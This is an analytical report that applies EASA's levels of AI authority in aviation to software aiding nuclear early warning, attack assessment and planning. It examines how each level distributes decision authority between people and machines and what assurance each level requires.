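# EASA's levels of AI authority applied to nuclear decision aids

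## EASA's AI guidance and the nuclear decision chain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft and drafts safety rules for the people who design, fly, maintain and direct them. Since 2020 it has sorted artificial intelligence in aviation into levels. A system's level depends on what the system does and how much authority it leaves to the end user, meaning the pilot, air traffic controller or other person who works with it. The levels range from software that only supplies information, near the bottom, to Level 3B at the top, where the software decides and acts and no one can override it. The level helps determine how much evidence EASA expects before it approves the system.

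A nuclear decision aid is software intended to inform or prepare a decision about nuclear weapons while leaving the formal decision to a person. Some aids would help with early warning, which means detecting and reporting a possible missile launch. Others would help with attack assessment, which means judging whether the warning is real, who is attacking, how large the attack is and what it is aimed at. Planning aids build, compare or adapt options for using nuclear forces. These aids differ in how much of the judgement is done before the person deciding sees the output, and EASA's levels attempt to grade something close to this.

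EASA has no role in nuclear weapons, and its AI documents vary widely in legal weight. A reader who sees "EASA's levels" in a citation cannot tell from that phrase whether it refers to exploratory guidance or a draft rule.

### Guidance, draft rules and their standing

EASA set up an internal AI task force in October 2018 and published its first AI Roadmap in February 2020, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The first Roadmap had three general levels: assistance to people, teaming between people and AI, and advanced automation. EASA based these levels on the applications that industry expected to build. The scale therefore began as a way to sort products that manufacturers had in mind and has no general theory of authority behind it, which matters when applying it to a missile-warning system.

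EASA sets out the details in a series of Concept Papers, which give applicants advance notice of what it is likely to require. It published Issue 01, which covered only Level 1, in December 2021, after a ten-week public consultation that spring. EASA described it as a first set of objectives and a baseline to refine later for Levels 2 and 3. Each objective is a numbered item that the applicant has to demonstrate. EASA released a draft extending the paper to Level 2 for consultation in February 2023, then published Roadmap 2.0 in May. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the finished Issue 02 to 6 March 2024.

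Issue 02 is the fullest finished version of the guidance, but EASA writes in the foreword that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The agency accepts no liability for the paper's accuracy or completeness and does not guarantee that an applicant who follows it will obtain an approval.

In practice, the paper has more influence than those disclaimers suggest. EASA staff may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, the document they use to settle a novel or disputed point with an applicant. In May 2023, Patrick Ky, then the agency's executive director, wrote in the foreword to EASA's Roadmap that certification projects were already applying the first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design where the existing rules fall short. Companies therefore have a strong reason to satisfy the guidance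 if they want a certificate. That reason doesn't apply to a defence ministry that isn't seeking one, so any influence the scale has on nuclear systems would have to come from its usefulness.

Issue 02 is also limited to machine learning, including deep learning. It leaves out logic- and knowledge-based programs, often called expert systems, though EASA says it will widen the scope in later issues. A warning program built entirely from hand-written rules would fall outside Issue 02 however much authority it had, but it would raise the same question of who decides.

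#### From Concept Paper to proposed rule

In 2023 EASA planned to first write a common "Part-AI" for all of aviation, with requirements for authorities, organisations and AI trustworthiness, and then adapt the existing regulations domain by domain. The terms of reference for the task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, keep the same order and name Issue 02 as the basis for the work. They list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those on airworthiness, drones, air traffic controllers' licences and ground handling.

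The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* page defines an NPA as draft regulatory material that the agency puts out for comment before it issues an Opinion or a Decision. An Opinion goes to the European Commission, which can turn it into binding law. EASA uses a Decision to issue its own specifications and guidance. NPA 2025-07 proposes a new set of "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, with accepted ways to comply and explanatory guidance. The comment period ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list.

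Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. These are Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. Level 3 had no draft rule.

Level 3, the part of the scale that matters most to anyone worried about machines acting alone, has the least settled text because it is covered only by a proposed Concept Paper. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) called it the last Concept Paper planned under the current Roadmap and a "vector of exploration" for the aviation community. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which would bring in the rule-based programs that Issue 02 leaves out. It also covers Level 3 applications, including operations in which the end user is at a remote site or not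 present at all.

EASA appears to have adopted no rule containing the levels as of mid-September 2026. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second NPA, applying the general framework to particular domains, would come in 2026. On 10 September 2026, Ryan found that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first NPA or issued the second. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that same week, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed".

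Binding law exists alongside EASA's scale. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets requirements for the high-risk ones, including human oversight. Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026, adds a paragraph to seven articles of EASA's founding law, the Basic Regulation. Rule-makers who adopt further aviation legislation under those articles on AI systems that serve as safety components must now take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. This does not oblige manufacturers to give their systems an AI level, and the levels remain EASA's own classification.

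EASA's wording has also changed between documents. A figure in the 2023 Roadmap starts at Level 1A, but EASA's conference paper of September 2026 credits the same Roadmap with four broad levels, starting at Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 2 was previously called "human-AI teaming" and is now "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". Most of these changes only tidy the wording, but Level 0 is a substantive addition for anyone grading a sensor system, because some of the system's software may never interact directly with an end user. Given these differences, a grade needs to cite the document it came from.

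#### A civil scale

EASA's authority comes from the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, and does not extend to nuclear forces. EASA's *FAQ n.19236* states that the regulation does not apply to aircraft while they carry out military, customs, police or similar activities under a member state's control. A missile-warning center is not an aircraft. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EASA lists no military domain among the use cases in Issue 02, which include visual landing guidance, automatic taxiing, corrosion inspection and runway debris detection.

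Any AI level attached to a nuclear decision aid is therefore an analyst's application of EASA's definitions and has no official status at the agency. EASA told the September conference that it did not want anyone, even other civil regulators, to copy its model unchanged. It offered common terminology and a list of questions to put to applicants. Several of those questions apply to nuclear decision aids with almost no rewording, including what decision the system may influence, what nobody should use it for, and whether the role it gives the person is realistic in abnormal operations.

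Some aviation decision aids also resemble the nuclear ones in form. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026, is a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty while they decide. Ryan quotes the firm's own description of the system, which includes the line "The pilot remains the decision-maker". Officers who speak about AI in nuclear command use nearly the same sentence about the president.

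### From sensor to order in the United States

The American chain is the best documented because Congress has held hearings on it and former officers have written about it at length. The table lists its steps in the order they would occur after a possible missile launch, with the kind of decision aid relevant to each.

| Step | Who acts | What they pass on | Relevant aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Crews who run infrared satellites and ground radars | Signs of a launch, then a track | Early warning |
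| Warning report | Missile-warning crews in Colorado; the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command | A report, with a statement of confidence | Early warning |
| Assessment conference | Duty officers at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center; senior commanders | A judgement on whether the attack is real, its source, size and targets | Attack assessment |
| Decision | The president, with advisers if there is time | A choice among prepared options, or no strike | Planning |
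| Order | Command-center officers | A coded and authenticated message | Transmission of orders |
| Execution | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | The launch | Outside the three kinds |

Satellites detect a launch first, from the heat of the rocket's exhaust. Radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Either kind of sensor can raise a false alarm. Warning crews want detections from both because the two work on different physics and are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

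The conference is a series of telephone calls involving increasingly senior people. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described three stages in a 1980 report to the Senate on false alerts. A missile display conference connected the warning and command centers, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and a missile attack conference brought in the president. Procedures and names may well have changed since. What matters for grading is that people at each stage decide whether to call in someone more senior, and that each of them works from a summary prepared at a lower level.

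Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president may consult military advisers but does not need their agreement, or that of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer on nuclear command and control. A military aide stays close by with a satchel that holds the prepared options and the means of reaching the command centers. The president picks an option and proves his identity with codes from a card. Officers then turn the choice into a short encrypted message, which launch crews check against codes they hold before acting.

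#### How many minutes

The flight time of the incoming missile limits the time available to respond. A land-based missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen minutes or less.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who spent much of his later career studying command systems, estimated how long several of the steps inside that limit take. He wrote that warning crews have about three minutes to reach a preliminary assessment once sensor data arrives. The briefing on the president's options could be as short as thirty seconds. Minuteman crews can fire about a minute after receiving a valid order, while submarine crews need considerably longer. In his 1990 memoir *An American Life*, Ronald Reagan wrote that he would have six minutes to decide, which he plainly thought absurd.

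These are estimates and recollections from different decades, so adding them up would give false precision, but they do show the order of magnitude. A president with six minutes cannot go back to the satellite data. He can ask a commander how sure he is, and the commander can ask the warning crew, but there is little time for checking beyond that. If software wrote the summary they are all reading, each person in the chain keeps their formal authority, but it is unclear how much practical authority they have.

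The six-minute limit also depends on policy. It applies to a president who wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. A president willing to retaliate later with surviving submarines can wait until the warheads land, when the attack is certain. A grade that assumes six minutes therefore applies only to the most hurried posture, and the same aid might deserve a different grade under a slower one.

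#### Other nuclear states

Russia comes closest to the American pattern. It has its own warning satellites and radars, and its president may have to decide whether to launch based only on a warning. The defence minister and chief of the General Staff also hold terminals linked to the command system. Russia inherited a back-up system called Perimeter from the Soviet Union, which can pass on launch orders if an attack has cut off the leadership. Outside experts disagree about how much of Perimeter works without people.

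China has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and has traditionally stored many of its warheads separately from their missiles. The US Defense Department reports that China is now expanding its early-warning systems and moving part of its force towards launching on warning, which would give it the same hurried assessment step.

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France keeps its weapons on submarines and aircraft. Neither country relies on firing before an attack lands. In each country, one elected leader decides whether to use them, and a British prime minister leaves sealed letters of instruction aboard each submarine in case no leader survives. It is easier to picture these two states using a planning aid than an aid that must assess an attack within three minutes.

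#### Where officials want AI

At a defence intelligence conference in October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, argued that AI could get information to leaders faster and give them more room to decide. He ruled out letting it make the decision for them. This use of AI belongs in the upper rows of the table, among the people who detect, report and assess. But Cotton was describing intentions, and a 2024 speech is weak evidence of what Strategic Command has installed since. The speech also doesn't establish which EASA level would apply. Software that speeds up a warning report could be at Level 0, Level 1 or higher, depending on what it does with the sensor data before an officer sees it.

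## How EASA grades human authority

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA uses a table and a few pages of rules to distinguish six levels. The applicant, usually a company seeking approval for a product, picks the level and has to justify the choice, a duty EASA numbers CL-01.

### Four functions a machine can take over

The scheme starts from a 2000 paper by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They divided human information processing into four stages and argued that each stage has a counterpart function that designers can automate. EASA uses these four functions. Information acquisition means sensing and recording input data. Information analysis covers work that would use a person's working memory and inference. Decision-making is selecting one option from several, and action implementation is carrying that option out.

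Avoiding a storm in flight involves all four. The radar collects echoes, and the crew or the software estimates where the storm will be in ten minutes, picks a new route, and turns the aircraft onto it. A designer could automate the estimate and leave the choice of route to the pilot, or automate everything.

In the 2000 model, each of the four functions can have its own degree of automation, so a full description of a system needs four ratings. EASA reduces these to a single level, which is easy to use but loses information. A program that sorts messages by time of arrival and a program that merges dozens of sensor feeds into one prediction are both Level 1A, as long as neither helps anyone choose what to do. The level therefore doesn't show how much each program shapes a person's view of events.

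EASA also borrowed a distinction between supporting a person and acting automatically from HARVIS, a research project that built its own scale on the four functions in 2019. In EASA's table, Levels 1A and 1B contain only support. Levels 2A and above include some automatic action, and EASA divides them by the kind of oversight the end user has.

### Authority and oversight

EASA defines authority as the ability of either the end user or the AI-based system to decide without first getting the other's approval. The definition concerns permission, so a pilot who accepts every suggestion for ten years still has full authority throughout, because he never needed the system's approval to refuse.

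EASA then describes four kinds of oversight, each with a matching amount of authority for the end user.

Under directed oversight, the end user has full authority and can actively monitor the tasks the system performs, cross-check every decision it makes and intervene in every action it takes.

Supervised oversight also lets the end user actively monitor the system and intervene in every action. But the system makes some decisions and takes some actions in what EASA calls "relative independence", while the user and the system maintain a shared picture of the situation. EASA classifies this as partial authority. The definition of this level no longer includes the ability to cross-check every decision.

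Under safeguarded oversight, the end user has limited authority. They oversee the operation as a whole and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. They may regain partial or full authority, depending on the concept of operations and on what happens. This arrangement depends heavily on the alert, since a person who waits for one is unlikely to catch a problem that the alerting function misses.

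Non-supervised operation involves no end user, so nobody is there to override anything.

### The six levels

The table below follows the classification in EASA's Issue 02, with the two entries for Level 1A merged into one row.

| AI level | EASA's name for it | What the system contributes to the high-level task | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Support to information acquisition or information analysis | Full |
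| 1B | Human assistance | Support to decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable |

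The table lists the end user's authority as "full" for the first three levels, 1A, 1B and 2A. A system can therefore go from displaying information to working the controls without any change in the user's formal authority. These three levels are distinguished by the system's function, and authority first changes at 2B. The common assurance that a human "remains the decision-maker" is compatible with all three, so it doesn't establish which level applies.

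At Level 2, the end user stays accountable for the operation. EASA considers that Levels 1 and 2 do not change existing practice on accountability, but it acknowledges that handing authority to the system at Level 3 will need separate treatment.

In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned against rules that could be read as granting AI systems operational authority, even limited authority, where safety is critical. The association wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. Under EASA's definitions, its objection would cover the upper half of the scale, starting at 2B, the first level at which the end user has less than full authority. EASA told Halldale that its draft rules classify systems by their level of authority, with the effect on safety as an additional criterion.

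### Where one level ends and the next begins

#### Between 1A and 1B

Level 1A covers any improvement to the information the end user receives. The system might put incoming messages in order, combine several sources or predict how a situation will develop. Level 1B begins when the system helps the end user choose between courses of action, whether there are two or many.

EASA explicitly states that a 1B system may also show only some of the available options. A system that discards nine out of ten options before anyone sees the list can therefore still leave the end user with full authority as EASA defines it, and the grade does not indicate that any options were discarded.

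The boundary between 1A and 1B depends more on the form of the output than on its influence. Suppose a program predicts that an aircraft will run out of fuel forty miles short of its destination. EASA's wording places this prediction at 1A, although it leaves the crew very little to decide. If the program listed two nearby airports as alternatives, it would move to 1B, but the list might well influence the crew less than the prediction.

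#### Between 1B and 2A

At level 1B, the end user selects the course of action. At level 2A, the system can select and act automatically, while the end user monitors everything and can override any of it. EASA's example is an aircraft reaching decision height, the point on an approach where the crew must either land or "go around" (abandon the approach and climb away). A 2A system could proceed with an automatic landing, and the pilot could override it by going around.

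Level 2A also includes systems that make no decisions. If the pilot decides and the system then carries out the whole sequence, as when an assistant configures the aircraft for its approach, EASA still puts the system at 2A. The phrase "directed decision" in the table therefore covers both machines that decide under close watch and machines that carry out someone else's decision.

#### Between 2A and 2B

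Systems at both level 2A and level 2B can decide and act. A 2B system can also take over some of the authority to decide, share an understanding of the situation with the end user and change the division of tasks as events unfold. EASA calls 2A "cooperation" and 2B "collaboration", and it uses these words more strictly than most people do.

In cooperation, the system helps the end user reach their own goal. It follows a division of tasks that the designers set in advance, and it gives feedback on the decisions and actions it carries out. It does not need to share the end user's understanding of the situation, and communication is not a central capability.

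In collaboration, the person and the system work together towards a shared goal. They have to exchange information continually, because either may need to take over a task the other was just doing. EASA concedes in a note that software represents a situation without being aware of it, but keeps the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

Two more terms make the distinction more exact. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that could be assigned to either the person or the system, and the allocation pattern is the set the system has at a given moment. In EASA's example, a system that manages an aircraft's altitude might have a scheme that lets it move the horizontal control surfaces, extend or retract the flaps, set thrust and engage the autopilot, but access nothing else on board. During cruise, its pattern might consist only of monitoring and managing speed. During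 the initial climb, it might include flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed.

The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A 2A system can therefore do quite different things in different phases of flight, provided its designers specified the changes in advance. It would become a 2B system if it and the pilot could work out a new division of labour during the flight.

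#### Between 2B and 3A

Level 2 requires that the end user be able to intervene in every decision or action of the system. At Level 3A, the end user can override the system only where safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. Someone supervising a large fleet can't follow each drone's decisions, and the design doesn't require them to.

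An override button is therefore not enough to keep a system at Level 2. An assessor has to ask what the button covers and when the person can use it.

#### Between 3A and 3B

Issue 02 separates levels 3A and 3B only by whether an end user is in the loop of operations, and EASA left refining that boundary to later guidance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, described the levels slightly differently, telling Halldale that people can override the AI's decisions at 3A but not at 3B.

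The two versions usually give the same level, but they may differ for a system that a person watches but cannot stop. Mitchell's wording puts that system at 3B. Under Issue 02, the person's presence suggests 3A, but the definition of safeguarded oversight requires some ability to override, which this person lacks. EASA's rule of assuming the higher level in doubtful cases would make it 3B as well.

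### Choosing a level step by step

Before the applicant uses the table, EASA asks for a list of the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise (objective CO-01). For each end user, the applicant then identifies the goals and high-level tasks that involve the system (CO-02).

A goal is the purpose of the joint work, such as managing an aircraft's flight profile. A high-level task is a group of smaller tasks that contributes to the goal, such as descending the aircraft. EASA wants this task described at the highest level at which the person and the system interact.

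Next the applicant decides what counts as "the system" (CO-03) and writes the concept of operations, including who does which tasks and under what conditions (CO-04). A functional analysis breaks the system's work into parts and assigns each part to a component (CO-06). Those documents feed the classification, for which EASA gives the following rules:

1. Grade the system by the high-level tasks that the end user performs with it. Do not slice it into small internal functions.
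2. Leave out tasks that a person performs alone, and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning.
3. If several levels apply, take the highest one the system reaches at its full capability.
4. In case of doubt, assume the higher level.
5. Treat the result as static.

EASA grades the high-level task and bans slicing it into smaller ones to prevent absurdly high grades. Any program makes many small selections that nobody supervises. A speech recogniser, for instance, decides whether it heard "five" or "nine". Taken alone, that selection would look like a non-supervised automatic decision, and a dictation tool would get the same 3B grade as a fully autonomous aircraft.

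The same rule gives the applicant some influence over the result, because a broad description of the task can subsume important selections. It is also hard to reconcile with the instruction to take the highest level met, since an assessor who looks at more functions tends to find a higher level. The assessor's wording of the high-level task can therefore determine the grade.

Because Issue 02 covers only machine learning, a trained model might receive a low level even if the installation it belongs to acts without anyone's approval. For example, the model could label an object and pass the label to an ordinary program that acts on it at once. The program's task doesn't count towards the classification. Proposed Issue 03 would narrow this gap by adding symbolic AI, but a reader still needs to know which components the assessor counted.

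EASA points out that its AI levels are static, unlike the usual scales of automation, on which a system can move up or down during a flight, for example when it enters a degraded mode. The AI level reflects the most the system can do. A system that displays information for months and can act by itself in one rarely used mode takes its level from that mode. This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to ask for, but it poorly describes what the system is doing at any particular moment, and EASA doesn't claim otherwise. EASA says the levels are meant to be a generic and consistent reference for all areas of aviation, used together with the system's criticality when setting objectives.

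### A radio-frequency suggestion at Level 1B

Air traffic controllers tell pilots by voice which radio frequency to use next. One of EASA's use cases is an application that recognises the frequency in these messages and suggests it to the pilot, who has to check and validate it before tuning the radio. EASA expects the application to reduce workload, or to help the pilot confirm a frequency when the audio is poor.

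The end user is the pilot, and the high-level task is roughly to change frequency as instructed. Picking the frequency out of the controller's speech is information acquisition and analysis, which would be level 1A. Proposing that frequency for the pilot to accept also supports decision-making, which is level 1B. The higher level applies, so the whole application is 1B. EASA gives it the same grade, on the grounds that the application gathers information and suggests it for validation before any action.

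EASA's boundary rules put this case at 1B rather than 1A, even though the controller has already chosen the frequency and the pilot is only checking whether the software heard it correctly. The rules explicitly describe the case as a choice between two alternatives, validating the suggestion or amending it. The threshold for 1B is therefore low, and showing someone a machine's entry to confirm or correct may be enough to cross it.

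The pilot may then tune the radio by hand, or the application may send the frequency to the aircraft's electronics once the pilot has accepted it. EASA classes both versions as 1B but expects them to need different levels of assessment. The automatic version is hard to reconcile with EASA's own overview, in which the end user carries out all actions at Level 1. A note in the boundary rules addresses this by allowing a Level 1 system to implement some actions automatically, depending on the concept of operations, without affecting its level. The application stays at Level 1 because the pilot makes the choice before anything happens.

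EASA records a risk of complacency and over-reliance even for this modest tool. A pilot who has seen several hundred correct suggestions may stop listening closely to the controller. The pilot would still have full authority, and the tool would still be graded 1B.

### A virtual co-pilot at Level 2B

EASA's use case on teaming between a pilot and an AI system is called Proxima. EASA's boundary rules use a virtual co-pilot of this kind as the example of Level 2B. The aircraft flies with a reduced crew, and the pilot and the virtual co-pilot share tasks and goals. They talk in natural language, which lets them revise strategies and decisions as they go.

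EASA uses a descent to illustrate how a pilot and a system might divide the work. The goal is to manage the flight profile, and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The system is responsible for speed and controls the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot is responsible for the aircraft's attitude and trim. EASA never allows a task to belong to both at once, so the pilot leaves the throttle alone while the system controls it, but Level 2 still requires that the pilot be able to intervene.

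A virtual co-pilot goes beyond 1B because it takes decisions and works the controls. It is 2B because it can renegotiate its tasks during the flight and takes some decisions in relative independence. It could have been 2A if its designers had fixed its tasks for each phase of flight in advance and left the pilot with full authority. Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, another of EASA's use cases, received a 2A grade partly because it carries out a predefined task for the crew.

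The system stays below 3A as long as the pilot can intervene in everything it does. That could be difficult to ensure in an aircraft with a reduced crew. If the designers also wanted the system to fly alone while the only pilot rested, and to wake him with an alert in an emergency, his authority in that mode would be limited and available only upon alerting. The rule about full capability would then put the whole system at 3A, even while the pilot is awake and collaborating with it normally.

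A system's EASA level depends on who can decide and act. EASA treats communication as necessary for collaboration, but fluent language does not by itself raise the level. For example, a chatbot that only answers a pilot's questions about the weather is a Level 1 system, even if it does so in fluent English.

Mitchell told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and the first 3B systems in 2050. If so, for years EASA will have little certification experience against which to test the boundaries between levels from 1B upwards, and anyone who applies them to another field must rely mainly on the definitions and a few hypothetical cases.

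### Level 0 and the newer guidance on Level 3

Issue 02 has no level for AI that works entirely in the background. The ban on slicing covers some of this AI, because applicants may not raise a grade on account of functions that the end user isn't supposed to oversee. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 puts background AI at Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", which acquires and analyses information without direct end-user interaction and without a link to decision-making.

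These are the same two functions as at Level 1A. Software reaches Level 1 when it directly supports an end user, so showing a program's output on someone's screen instead of sending it to an internal data feed can raise its grade even if the program doesn't change.

A Level 0 system must have no direct interaction with people and no link to decision-making. The first condition is fairly easy to check. The second is harder to establish, because people seldom pay for analysis that has no bearing on any decision. A strict reading of it would exclude nearly every system, while a looser one would admit any program whose output passes through enough other software before a person sees it. EASA's one-line description in the conference paper doesn't make clear which reading the agency intends.

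At the other end of the scale, Proposed Issue 03 begins to add detail to Level 3. EASA's announcement distinguishes between remote and absent end users. This distinction closely matches the split between 3A and 3B in Issue 02, which already described 3A as operating under the end user's remote monitoring.

The classification table in Issue 02 mentions only authority, so "remote" does not mean physically distant. The word is easy to misread because a drone operator is far from both the aircraft and its individual decisions. Someone sitting beside a machine who can step in only after an alert has the authority of a 3A end user, while a distant operator who can check and reverse every action could still be working with a Level 2 system.

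A second-hand account of the draft describes two arrangements for overseeing Level 3 systems. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy the human-oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. EASA's final wording may differ, so any grade that depends on these terms should not be assigned until that wording is available.

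Issue 02 assigns every kind of oversight to an end user, so its terms don't easily cover delegated oversight. A system watched only by other software would presumably be at 3B, because no end user takes part in the operation, but its developer could still truthfully describe it as overseen. An assessor who reads "oversight" in a Level 3 document would need to check whether it means oversight by a person.

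EASA also hasn't settled who is responsible for what a Level 3 system does. One of the questions it suggested to other regulators in September 2026 was who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

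## What each level requires in assurance

EASA uses two separate scales to set how much an applicant has to prove. The AI level, which depends on the system's function and the end user's authority, determines which objectives apply. The assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure would be, determines how rigorously the applicant has to satisfy them.

### Two scales for one system

Chapter D of Issue 02 lists about 130 objectives in a grid, with a column for each assurance level. Each cell shows whether the applicant should satisfy the objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may choose whether to satisfy it. "With independence" means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. Colours show which AI levels each objective applies to.

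The grid can become a requirement on a certification project. EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective and to plan the system's development accordingly. It refers applicants to chapter D for how the objectives vary with classification and criticality.

In the same chapter, EASA notes that the AI level is "rather independent from the criticality of the application", and that even a Level 1A application could be safety critical. A display that shows a crew flying in cloud where the mountains are would be 1A, but an error in it could kill everyone on board. It would need far more evidence than Recommended Cruise Level, a small Collins Aerospace neural network that suggests altitudes to pilots and would be 1B under EASA's definitions because it helps them choose. *Finding Common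 Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the network's developer and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated it as a level D function, the lowest airborne level in EASA's grid.

Engineers set the assurance level by asking what would happen if a function failed or gave a wrong output. In aviation, level A is for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Regulators want such failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for that long, so regulators look at how carefully the developer specified, built and checked it. At higher assurance levels, the developer must take more care over these steps and provide more evidence of having done so.

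### What a higher AI level adds

The colour code in EASA's grid shows whether an objective applies at every level from 1A to 2B, from 1B upwards, from 2A upwards, or only at 2B. An applicant who moves up the scale therefore keeps all the existing objectives and takes on new ones.

The table below lists some of the main objectives and the lowest level at which each could apply, judging by its wording. An applicant would still have to follow EASA's colours, under which an objective may start at a different level.

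| AI level | Objectives | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | EXP-10, EXP-11, EXP-15, ET-02, ET-08 | Work out which outputs need explaining, and explain them clearly and in time; prevent over-reliance; assess the risk that users lose skills |
| 1B | EXP-12 | Give explanations that help the end user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| 2A | HF-04 | Enable the system to ask the end user to cross-check a decision it has taken |
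| 2B | HF-03, HF-09 | Support a shared picture of the situation; let the person and the system change who does what |

#### Explaining outputs to the end user

Ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concern operational explainability, which means explaining the system's outputs to the person who uses it. Engineers and certifiers need more technical explanations. The applicant has to make the operational explanations clear and valid, and match their detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. Under EXP-15 the applicant also decides when each explanation will be available, based on the urgency of the situation, and under EXP-16 the user can ask for more. Bezzecchi and colleagues consider operational explainability especially critical at Levels 1 and 2, where people still use or oversee the output.

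Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, the applicant has to train users to respond when the software reports that its output is uncertain or that it is operating outside the conditions its designers specified. Users also need to know about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them.

In a missile-warning center, these objectives would conflict. Bruce Blair estimated that the crew has about three minutes to reach a preliminary assessment. An explanation short enough to read in that time might give only a missile type and a confidence figure, which wouldn't help an officer judge whether the model was right. The officer could ask for more detail, but reading it would take up some of the three minutes.

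#### Over-reliance and lost skills

Under ET-02, the applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". The same objective covers emotional attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation. No useful tool could meet this objective if it were taken literally, and EASA records a risk of over-reliance even for its modest radio-frequency application. Waller's slides show that EASA plans to move over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors, alongside the objectives on user error and how the system communicates. Those objectives give a designer more guidance than a flat prohibition does.

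ET-08 requires an assessment of de-skilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people no longer practise, followed by training to reduce the risk. Pilots can practise manual flying on ordinary flights. Warning officers see test launches and space launches, but none has seen a nuclear attack. If software took over the first look at the data, only exercises could maintain the officers' ability to recognise an attack unaided.

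#### Who checks whom

HF-04 applies when procedures require someone to validate a decision made by the system. The applicant should then design the system so that it can request a cross-check from the end user. Nuclear forces use a similar safeguard, the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people for certain steps. The rule works because each person can recognise a wrong step, but an officer cross-checking software may have only the software's own explanation to compare its decision with.

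Under HF-07, the applicant should design the system to detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist that user. A pilot's decisions can usually be checked against some agreed measure, such as whether the aircraft is descending towards high ground, but no comparable measure exists for a commander's judgement that a missile warning is probably false. The software could only compare that judgement with its own assessment, so it would issue an alert even when the commander was right to doubt that assessment.

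Several nearby objectives also add capabilities. Under HF-05, the system should be able to spot a suboptimal strategy and propose a better one, and under HF-08 it should propose alternatives and support its positions. EASA pairs HF-05 with the ability to act on the end user's rejection, which makes sense for a virtual co-pilot. But a defence ministry that copied the whole list as a set of safeguards would be ordering software designed to argue for its own proposals to the people making the decision.

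#### Effects on existing rules

EASA expects Levels 1A, 1B and 2A to have no impact on the regulatory framework for certifying aircraft products. For Level 2B, where the end user gives up some authority, it expects to need new guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications.

Aircraft maintenance rules rely on a person's signature to close each job and release the aircraft to service. Level 1 fits these rules. Level 2 may fit if a person still signs off the system's work, though this could limit what the system may do. Level 3 does not fit, because aircraft would fly until a system found a fault and withdrew them, without a person declaring each one fit to fly.

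### The ceiling on machine learning

EASA says it will initially accept an application, whatever its AI level, only if its machine-learning constituents contain no items at the highest assurance levels. A constituent is the part of the system that holds the trained model and the software directly around it. For airborne equipment, the excluded levels are A and B. Ground systems for air traffic management use two other scales, AL and SWAL, and EASA excludes AL 1 to 3 and SWAL 1 and 2.

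The table lines these scales up as EASA's grid does. The second column gives the usual airworthiness meaning of each airborne level.

| Airborne level | Worst effect of a failure | Ground levels in the same column | Does EASA initially accept machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | AL 1, SWAL 1 | No |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | AL 2 | No |
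| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload | AL 3, SWAL 2 | In the air, yes; on the ground, no |
| No equivalent | No equivalent | AL 4, SWAL 3 | Yes |
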